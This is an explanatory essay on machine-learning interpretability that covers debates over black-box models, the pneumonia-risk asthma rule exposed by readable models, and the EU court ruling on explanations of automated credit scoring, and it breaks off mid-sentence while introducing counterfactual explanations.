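# Interpretability as a grand challenge in computer science: what it would take and which applications require interpretable models

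## What interpretability means and when it is said to be necessary

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. It takes in data, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a prediction. A model is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it gets from the data to the prediction, and many of the most accurate models are hard to interpret. In April 2019 Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in the journal *Science* that finding out how such systems make decisions was one of the grand challenges of computer science. She had informally asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided methods such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A substantial majority said their main reason was that they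 did not know how to interpret the results.

Holm granted that this was a serious objection. An engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction with physical models that other people can evaluate. But she thought it hasty to reject all black boxes, meaning models whose workings people cannot follow. Scientists and engineers also rely on judgment and experience that they cannot fully explain, and everyone else still accepts their conclusions.

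Holm described three cases for using a black box. The simplest is a task where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, and the usual example is advertising. Her own example was image segmentation in materials science, which involves assigning every pixel in a picture of a material's internal structure to an object. Doing this by hand is so slow that researchers design doctoral theses to need as little of it as possible, and a few disputed pixels do no harm. The second case is a black box that gives the best results available, even where errors are serious. Her examples were systems that help radiologists find cancers and, in the future, cars that drive more safely than people do. Finally, a black box can prompt new research, as when a network distinguished men's retinas from women's, which nobody had noticed were different.

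Holm conceded that the first two cases assume an ideal black box and a user who can work out the costs and say unambiguously what the best result would be. She noted that real systems are biased, fail outside the conditions they were trained in and are easy to fool, and that a bias can hide some of the costs the user is trying to weigh. She also accepted that a black box cannot provide causes or understanding. Hidden costs most weaken the case for using a black box because it gives the best results, since a claim about best results is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

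### The terms

Writers in this field use its main terms loosely. Five of them carry most of the argument.

- An interpretable model is one whose own structure lets a person follow how it gets from inputs to output. A list of three if-then rules is an example.
- A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers is a black box of the complex sort.
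- A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training, such as a statement that debt counted most against one applicant.
- An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. "Your debt was too high" is unfaithful if debt is not among the model's inputs.
- AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with an AUC of 0.9 puts about 90 such pairs in a hundred in the right order.

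A high AUC can overstate how well a model performs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine in which the sample behind a reported AUC included many obvious cases, which inflated it.

A model's type does not guarantee that anyone can follow it, either. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. *No silver bullet* argues that reading even a small decision tree by eye is a poor way to find the reason for a prediction, because the conditions that lead to the prediction can include arbitrarily many that made no difference to it. The reader then gets a reason that is correct but includes irrelevant conditions. The paper proposes computing the minimal reason instead, which is quick for trees and rule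 lists.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends the opposite default to Holm's: building an interpretable model from the start instead of trying to explain a black box afterwards.

Much of Rudin's case concerns accuracy. She argues that, contrary to a common belief, complex models often predict no better than simpler ones when the data come as a table of meaningful features (input variables such as age). She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them about cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team read its models, found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came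 from, and corrected them. The most accurate models at the end had few terms. This is only one project, but a contest on a fixed dataset could not have shown these gains, because contestants don't go back to repair the data.

Her other main argument is that post-hoc explanations mislead. An explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would itself be an interpretable model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the people who receive it cannot tell which group their own case is in. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly every prediction can be unfaithful to the black box, because it may use quite different features. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a work in the philosophy of science, calls such an account a "how-possibly explanation" because it gives one way the black box might work.

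An account of part of what a model computes can be exactly right without reproducing the model, so the argument from imperfect agreement is weaker than it seems. But partial accounts can leave out the part that matters, as Rudin's example of saliency maps shows. These maps mark the parts of an image that are said to have influenced a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

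Some of the harm she describes comes from secrecy rather than complexity. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's proprietary model, which rated the air as good while other models called it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why. If a complex model is public, they can at least see which variables it uses and analyze its parts, but they may not even be able to submit a test case to a simple model that is secret. The owner could make the simple model readable by publishing it. Secrecy also encourages complexity, because competitors can easily reconstruct a secret model that is too simple. Research on interpretability can help with complexity, while secrecy is a matter for law and contracts.

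Rudin therefore ends by suggesting a policy that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and expert labor. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* likewise argues that interpretability requires more specialist work but need not reduce accuracy. A harder objection is that the interpretable model might still be less accurate after that work is done. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable methods in medicine, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five variables with a clear physiological rationale and catches 75% of arrests, while the other combines hundreds of variables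 in ways that are hard to interpret and catches 85%. The paper first replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose this year. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, Watson and colleagues hold that doctors must use whatever gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

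Holm and Rudin agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Like Holm, Rudin and colleagues do not require interpretability for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or for outputs that people can verify or correct afterwards. Their example of the latter, the segmentation of heart chambers, is nearly the same as Holm's. They disagree with Holm about self-driving cars, where they think that even a very reliable system is a problem if it crashes and no reason is available. For most other high-stakes uses, the disagreement depends on the empirical question of whether an interpretable model can predict as well as the black box. If it can, the black box no longer gives the best results, and Holm's argument for it fails. Rudin has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. That is considerable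 experience, but most of it is with tabular data, where her argument is strongest.

### When an explanation is needed

High stakes may not be the right test for whether a system needs to be interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list aircraft collision avoidance, where mistakes can be very serious, among the systems that need no explanation. They argue that a system can do without one if mistakes have no significant consequences, or if engineers have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so well that people trust it despite its imperfections.

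Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability is needed when people have specified the problem incompletely. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as a tracking system's uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender who wants fair decisions may have no definition of fairness complete enough to program. Sometimes the system pursues a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical program optimizes cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may also conflict in ways nobody fully understands. And a scientist who wants knowledge cannot state in advance what would count as having it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of the ways to make the effects of these gaps visible,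 which leaves room for other kinds of evidence.

Lipton also traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what accuracy tests measure and what matters once a model is in use. He adds that the word covers several aims: trusting a model, finding causes, knowing whether it will carry over to new conditions, getting useful information from it, and checking that it is fair. These aims call for different evidence. If trust only means confidence that the model performs well, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. Even a perfectly readable model shows only associations, which scientists then have to test to find causes. Accuracy and AUC are poor evidence of fairness. A claim that an application needs interpretability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the aim. Lipton also warns that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end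 up with explanations that are plausible but false.

The aim also determines how much of the model needs explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate global interpretability, knowing the patterns in a model as a whole, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision. Someone looking for bias needs global interpretability, while a rejected loan applicant needs local interpretability. A model can offer one without the other. Rudin describes a lending model made of hundreds of rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Meeting any one of them is enough for a refusal, whatever else is in the applicant's file, so the bank need only show a refused applicant one rule that she met, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts.

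### Two versions of the grand challenge

Holm's grand challenge was to understand how black boxes make their decisions. Rudin and colleagues use the same phrase for a different project, that of building models which need no separate explanation, and they set out ten technical problems in it. The general task is to choose, from some family of models, the one that minimizes

average error on the data + C × (a penalty for being hard to interpret),

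where C sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for readability. For a decision tree the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answers. With C at 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth having.

Several of the ten problems concern tables of data, and their difficulty is mostly computational. The models are small decision trees and rule lists, scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points, and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input, each of which a person can plot and read. Finding the best small tree is a hard search problem. Older algorithms grow a tree one split at a time and never go back to fix a bad one. On a classic test problem, the 1984 algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of new cases, while a newer method that optimizes the whole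 tree produced one with 9 leaves that was right on 73%. In 2021 such methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes.

Another group concerns images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. One approach is to have the network reason from cases. Rudin and colleagues describe a network that recognizes 200 species of bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of its training images, such as the bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. Its accuracy is comparable to that of a black box. Another approach is to train a network so that each concept passes through its own unit. This is much harder when nobody has labeled the concepts. In Holm's field, materials science, experts often do not know which patterns matter, so they cannot check whether a network has found them.

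The remaining problems are more varied. They include plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions without creating false clusters, building physical laws into models, describing the full set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and understanding systems that learn from rewards which actions to take, such as how to adjust a diabetic's insulin.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks that have already been trained, which none of the above does. It tries to reverse-engineer them from their internal activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Two leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,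 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Interpretability is still in demand. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more.

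### What would count as success

Researchers can check a prediction against the right answer, but as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, nobody knows what the right explanation of a model looks like. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore propose evaluating explanations at three levels, which make a reasonable first standard for both versions of the challenge.

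The most demanding level of evaluation has people do the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose, the researcher measures whether doctors diagnose better with it, and compares the benefit with that of explanations written by other people. A less demanding level still uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would reverse that output. The least demanding level involves no people and scores a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of terms in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level suitable mainly when studies with people have already validated that kind of model.

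Their caution about stand-ins looks justified. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests whether six measures of explanation quality give worse scores to explanations that have been damaged by known amounts. Some failed, and measures that reward simplicity gave better scores to the damaged explanation than to the intact one. The paper proposes instead to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone and see how close they come on new data. That tests how much information an explanation carries, but finding out whether a person can use it still requires the two levels of evaluation that involve people.

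### Five questions for any application

Taken together, these arguments suggest five questions to ask before demanding an interpretable model, or waiving the demand.

1. Can errors be counted soon after the decision? An advertiser learns within minutes whether anyone clicked. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Where the count is quick and complete, a record of results can do much of the work of an explanation.

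2. Is someone owed reasons? No accuracy figure tells a rejected applicant what to contest or what to change.

3. Must a person check single outputs? A cardiologist can see whether a program has outlined a heart chamber correctly and needs no account of how it did so. A judge cannot see from a risk score whether it is right, and has no way to adjust it for facts the model lacks without knowing what went into it.

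4. Could the model pass its tests for a reason that fails in use? Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that learned to call every orange object a basketball would do well on held-out pictures from the same set, and would fail at the first pumpkin.

5. Is there an interpretable model of equal accuracy? The answer can differ from case to case within one application. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compared interpretable rules with XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, on 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors. Where two interpretable models both certified a decision, relying on them cost essentially nothing in accuracy. Most of the loss came from kidneys that only one of them certified, and XGBoost found those harder too.

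## Pneumonia risk: a readable model exposes a dangerous rule

Doctors who treat pneumonia have to decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to send home with antibiotics. Treatment at home is much cheaper, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable there, but a wrong choice can be fatal. In the 1990s, a group centered on the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which patients were safe to send home.

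In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input one fixed weight. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% died. The team built its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

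The test matched the doctor's problem by measuring how many of the patients a model picked out as likely to survive had died. When each model picked out about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those died. Whether the models picked out 10% or 60% of the patients, their error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. The models differed far more in size. The smallest used nine facts about the patient and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 fitted numbers. Cooper and colleagues remarked that it was difficult to see what the network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

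### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program produced rules that a doctor could check. One example in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), classes patients as low risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned a rule, which later became famous, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

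That rule does not appear in either of these two papers. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015). Caruana had worked on the original project, and he and his new colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the 14,199 patients, so the story does not depend on his memory alone.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the prediction to choose whom to admit would therefore have sent home asthma patients, whose low death rate depended on being admitted.

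The team assumed that the neural network had also learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They knew of several ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

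Readable models revealed the asthma pattern, and researchers inferred, very plausibly, that the neural network had learned it too. Retellings sometimes present this inference as fact. For example, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes the pattern as something that a black box learned.

Choosing the readable model over the neural network seems to have sacrificed very little accuracy, although the decision is often taken as a trade of accuracy for safety. Caruana and colleagues report that the network's AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and that its lead on the 14,199 patients was only about 0.02. The wider gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), who trained on 1,601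 patients and tested on 686. But in that study a set of 35 readable rules reached 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients, and the team suspected that the way it selected variables had hurt its performance on the full set. The wider gap therefore mostly reflects a poorly fitted logistic regression model.

### How a generalized additive model works

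For their new analysis, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which has this formula:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the outcome, 1 for a death and 0 for survival, so E[y] is the patient's probability p of dying. The function g converts this probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which separate effects can be added. A 10% risk, for example, has log-odds of about −2.2. The baseline is b0, each x_j is one fact about the patient, and f_j is the curve that gives the amount to add for that fact. Logistic regression requires every f_j to be a straight line, but this model allows any shape, so the risk can be flat up to age 50 and climb afterwards.

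A sum of single curves misses effects that depend on two inputs together. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map with one input on each axis. One such pair in the pneumonia data is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest, possibly because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The model kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs, for 56 terms in all.

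Microsoft Research developed a current version of this method, called the explainable boosting machine. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it fits the curves by boosting, which means building a model from many small corrections. Together with Caruana's outline of the original algorithm, their account gives these steps:

1. Start with flat curves, so that every patient has the average risk.
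2. Take one input, such as age, and fit a very small decision tree to the model's current errors using that input alone. The tree divides patients into a few age ranges and moves the prediction for each range slightly up or down.
3. Do the same for the next input, and keep going round all of them. The sum of all the small trees for age is the age curve.
4. Freeze the single curves, search the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter together, and fit terms for the most important pairs.
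5. Shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, and put the difference into the baseline.
6. Repeat the process on random samples of the patients and average the results. The spread between the repeats shows how uncertain each part of a curve is.

Caruana and colleagues compared the resulting model with random forests and LogitBoost, two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. They also trained a model on a much larger dataset to predict which of a hospital's patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The training data covered 195,901 patients, with 3,956 facts about each.

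| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model ranked first on the pneumonia data, though the differences are small. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about this work, it was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. If the model had existed then, the team would not have had to choose between accuracy and a model they could check.

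### Reading the curves and changing one

A doctor reads each curve as a graph with the input along the bottom and the added risk up the side. Values above zero raise the patient's risk, and each increase of 1.0 more than doubles the odds of death. The age curve stays at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

The asthma term was negative, as it had been in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more extensive care, and wanted this investigated before anyone changed the terms. In his talk, Caruana adds a history of heart disease to these conditions.

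Another oddity came from how the data were recorded. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever compiled the database had entered both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero, the value for 91% of patients. The age curve also had small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether the first reflected retirement and a change of insurance, and whether the second arose because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but they could not tell.

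An expert can easily edit a term by redrawing its curve or by deleting it, which sets its contribution to zero for every patient. Because every curve averages zero, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

Consider a 40-year-old with asthma. The baseline is −2.2. Suppose, for illustration, that her age contributes −0.3 and all her other facts apart from asthma contribute a total of −0.4. Her total without the asthma term is then −2.9. The probability for a total t is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

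| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned: −0.4 | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| Deleted: 0 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| Redrawn: +0.4 | −2.5 | 7.6% |

If the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 5%, she goes home under the model as learned but stays in the hospital under either repair. The two repairs are not equally good. Deleting the term means assuming that asthma makes no difference, when untreated asthma patients are in much more danger than others. Redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the data, because the data include no asthma patients whom doctors sent home. The +0.4 would have to come from an expert's judgment or another study.

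### Why good test results could not reveal the fault

The researchers tested their models on a random sample of patients held out from the same records. The asthma patients in that sample had also gone to intensive care and survived more often, so treating asthma as protective made a model more accurate on the test. Repairing the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's score.

The test measured how likely a patient was to die with normal hospital care, but the decision depended on how likely the patient was to die if sent home. The two risks are probably close for a healthy 25-year-old, but asthma is associated with a lower risk under normal care and a higher risk at home. The effect of the condition is mixed up with the effect of the treatment patients received, which statisticians call confounding. Caruana points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who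 wants to know what will happen under normal care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

More data of the same kind, even from a million patients, would only have made the pattern more certain. Testing the model at other hospitals would not have revealed the problem if doctors there also rushed asthma patients into intensive care.

The 2005 study shows how convincing such results can look. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them died or became critically ill. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those also died or became critically ill. The network could apparently have sent 114 more people home without any more harm. But doctors had kept 132 of its 394 patients in hospital. The estimate assumes that these patients would have done just as well at home, though Cooper and colleagues acknowledge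 that nobody knows whether they would have.

### Could something else have caught it?

The researchers had anticipated the general problem. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that a model trained only on inpatients could learn only the risk of dying in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. To check that assumption, someone could have gone through the 46 inputs and asked which ones change how doctors treat a patient. Asthma would have been an early candidate. This is a simple form of causal analysis that can be done without an interpretable model.

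Its weakness is that it finds only what somebody thinks to ask about. Caruana's main argument for readable models is that people do not have to know in advance what to look for. The heart-rate gap supports him, since it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it beforehand. But reading the asthma rule showed only that something was wrong. To explain it, the team needed knowledge that was not in the model, namely what hospitals do with asthma patients.

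Once the team thought to check asthma, they could also have tested the neural network by comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. In an additive model with no pair term for asthma, one such comparison is enough, because asthma adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. In a neural network, the effect of asthma can depend on everything else about the patient, so a reassuring result for one patient may not hold for another. Checking many patients would probably have exposed a pattern this broad, but it might still have missed one confined to, say, young women with a normal temperature.

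A clinical trial would be the most direct test. Cooper and colleagues ruled out assigning patients to home or hospital at random, because some very sick people would be sent home. They suggested giving the model's predictions to a random subset of doctors instead. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial on 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. A trial like this can catch faults whatever their cause, including ones that would not look odd to someone reading the model. But it exposes patients to those faults before it detects them, and a harm limited to asthma patients could be hidden in the average if few of them took part. A good result could also depend partly on the doctors, since a doctor who sees that her patient is wheezing may ignore the model's score.

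Researchers should read the model before running a trial because reading it is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. They should still run the trial even if the curves look sensible, because reading a model and testing it serve different purposes.

### What can go wrong when people read a model

Curves can mislead when inputs overlap. Asthma patients often wheeze, and wheezing is a separate input, so some of the benefit of intensive care may have ended up in the wheezing curve. Asthma also counts toward another input, the patient's number of diseases. Caruana and colleagues concede that the curves for correlated inputs would change if they added or removed inputs and retrained the model, so a curve doesn't show an input's causal effect on patients.

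The pair terms create a further ambiguity. Part of the effect of age can go in either the age curve or the map for age and cancer without changing the predictions, so the same model can have several sets of pictures. Caruana handles this with a convention that the algorithm puts as much as it can into the single curves and leaves only the remainder to the pairs. That makes the pictures easier to read, but a reader who doesn't know the convention could draw the wrong conclusion from a seemingly straightforward curve.

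Overlap between inputs also affects how a model can be repaired. If the researchers had removed asthma from the data before training, the model could have reconstructed much of its effect from wheezing and other related inputs, and there would have been no asthma term for anyone to notice. Caruana therefore advises people to keep suspect inputs during training and edit their terms afterwards. Deleting a term from a finished model leaves the other curves unchanged, so they don't absorb any more of its effect. But they keep whatever part they absorbed during training, which is a reason to check the related curves too.

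Readers also need enough medical knowledge to recognize a suspicious pattern. Any doctor would question a rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Fewer would question the chest-pain term, and even the researchers could not decide whether the jump at 86 was real. An expert may also "correct" a pattern that is surprising but true. The best defense is to check an odd curve against the records, as the team did with heart rate.

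Larger models are harder to inspect. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Instead of showing them all, Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much each one added to that patient's risk. One patient's high score came mainly from 19 hospital stays in the past year and other recent visits, and another's from a series of chemotherapy drugs. This sorting explains a single prediction well, but it is a poor way to find another error like the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk never reaches the top of the list. To find one, someone would have to read the bottom of the list for patients who seem to be safe.

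### Newer evidence, and what happens when conditions change

Recent benchmarks agree with the 2015 results on accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote figures from the explainable boosting machine's own documentation, in which it has an AUC of 0.898 on a heart disease dataset, against 0.895 for logistic regression, 0.890 for a random forest and 0.851 for XGBoost. It also matches XGBoost on income and card fraud data. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained it on the heart data themselves, they got a similar AUC of 0.887, and extensive tuning changed almost nothing. Logistic regression did about as well as any other method on this small medical dataset.

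All these comparisons test a model on patients much like those it learned from, but hospitals also need to know how well it will work elsewhere or in five years. The pneumonia project has an encouraging example. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, by Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), sorts patients into five risk classes using a score called the PSI, which is based on 20 facts about each patient. The score was derived from 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in the machine-learning study. The 2005 study reports that the PSI also predicted deaths well among 2,287 patients from a later study at five other institutions.

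Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that we should expect this, because treatment guidelines and record-keeping in medicine keep changing, and a complex model fits details that soon stop being true. Using data from 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019, he compared a neural network with a logistic regression on a few measurements chosen by experts. The network's AUC fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 on later patients, while the logistic regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739.

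Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because it was more stable. A hospital would probably care more that the network still ranked the later patients slightly better, at 0.760 against 0.739. The size of the fall in the network's score is also hard to interpret, because networks often score much higher in training than on any new patients, and the passage of time may explain only part of the difference. Still, the network's early score was a very bad guide to its later one, which matters to anyone who has to decide in advance how far to rely on the network.

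His wider survey, which he presents as exploratory, covers 15 fields. Conditions keep shifting in ten of them, and simple models did better than complex ones in eight of the ten. One of the two exceptions was predicting which psychiatric patients would return to hospital. The complex model did better on the test data, but a later analysis of its failures showed that it relied on when patients received their medication, which followed the nurses' shift changes, so a new shift schedule could eliminate its advantage. Choosing a simple model would not have prevented the asthma rule, however, since logistic regression had learned it too.

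## A refused phone contract: what the law requires of automated credit decisions

Doctors needed to read the pneumonia model because it contained a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Someone refused credit needs to know what counted against her. European and American law both entitle her to reasons, and the main European ruling on what those reasons must contain came from a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

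A mobile operator in Austria refused to enter into or extend a contract with a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had carried out the assessment. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, describes what followed in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

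CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to tell her no more than it already had. It had given her a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data about her were "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at its forecast of her behavior. That ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

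The Vienna Administrative Court therefore had to work out exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a band of ages that all count alike.

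The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true. The court had good reason to doubt the account, because the information CK received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

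A formula that gives a few facts equal weight is about as simple as a scoring model can be, so complexity was probably not the obstacle here. Either the agency's description was true and it kept most of a readable model secret, or the description was false and CK received an easily understood account that did not describe how the decision was made.

### What the Court of Justice decided

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governed the case. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly agreed. Where the company relies on a contract or agreement, the person can express her view, contest the result and demand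 that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Before the ruling, an agency could argue that it only supplied the score and that the other company made the decision.

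Lawyers had long disagreed about whether these articles together create a right to an explanation, according to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups. The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The Court of Justice settled the question on February 27, 2025. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision without understanding what led to it, so Article 15 must give them a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language.

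Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. The company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, but the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

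The words "actually applied" matter most for CK because they in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one she was shown, the agency has to explain how it reached the result used in the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it said it had obtained by equal weighting. She can also demand the profile itself, since it is her personal data.

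Austrian law, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires weighing the interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

That procedure partly meets the expert's concern about verification, because a judge who has the material can compare the agency's account with what it did, even if CK never sees other people's scores. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The procedure's weakness is that somebody has to bring a case first. The contract was worth 120 euros a year, but the Court ruled more than five years after CK first won in Austria, and the dispute then went back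 to Vienna.

### Changing the data and running the model again

The Court also suggested a form that an explanation might take. For profiling like this, it said, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. In its usual form, it is the answer to a search problem:

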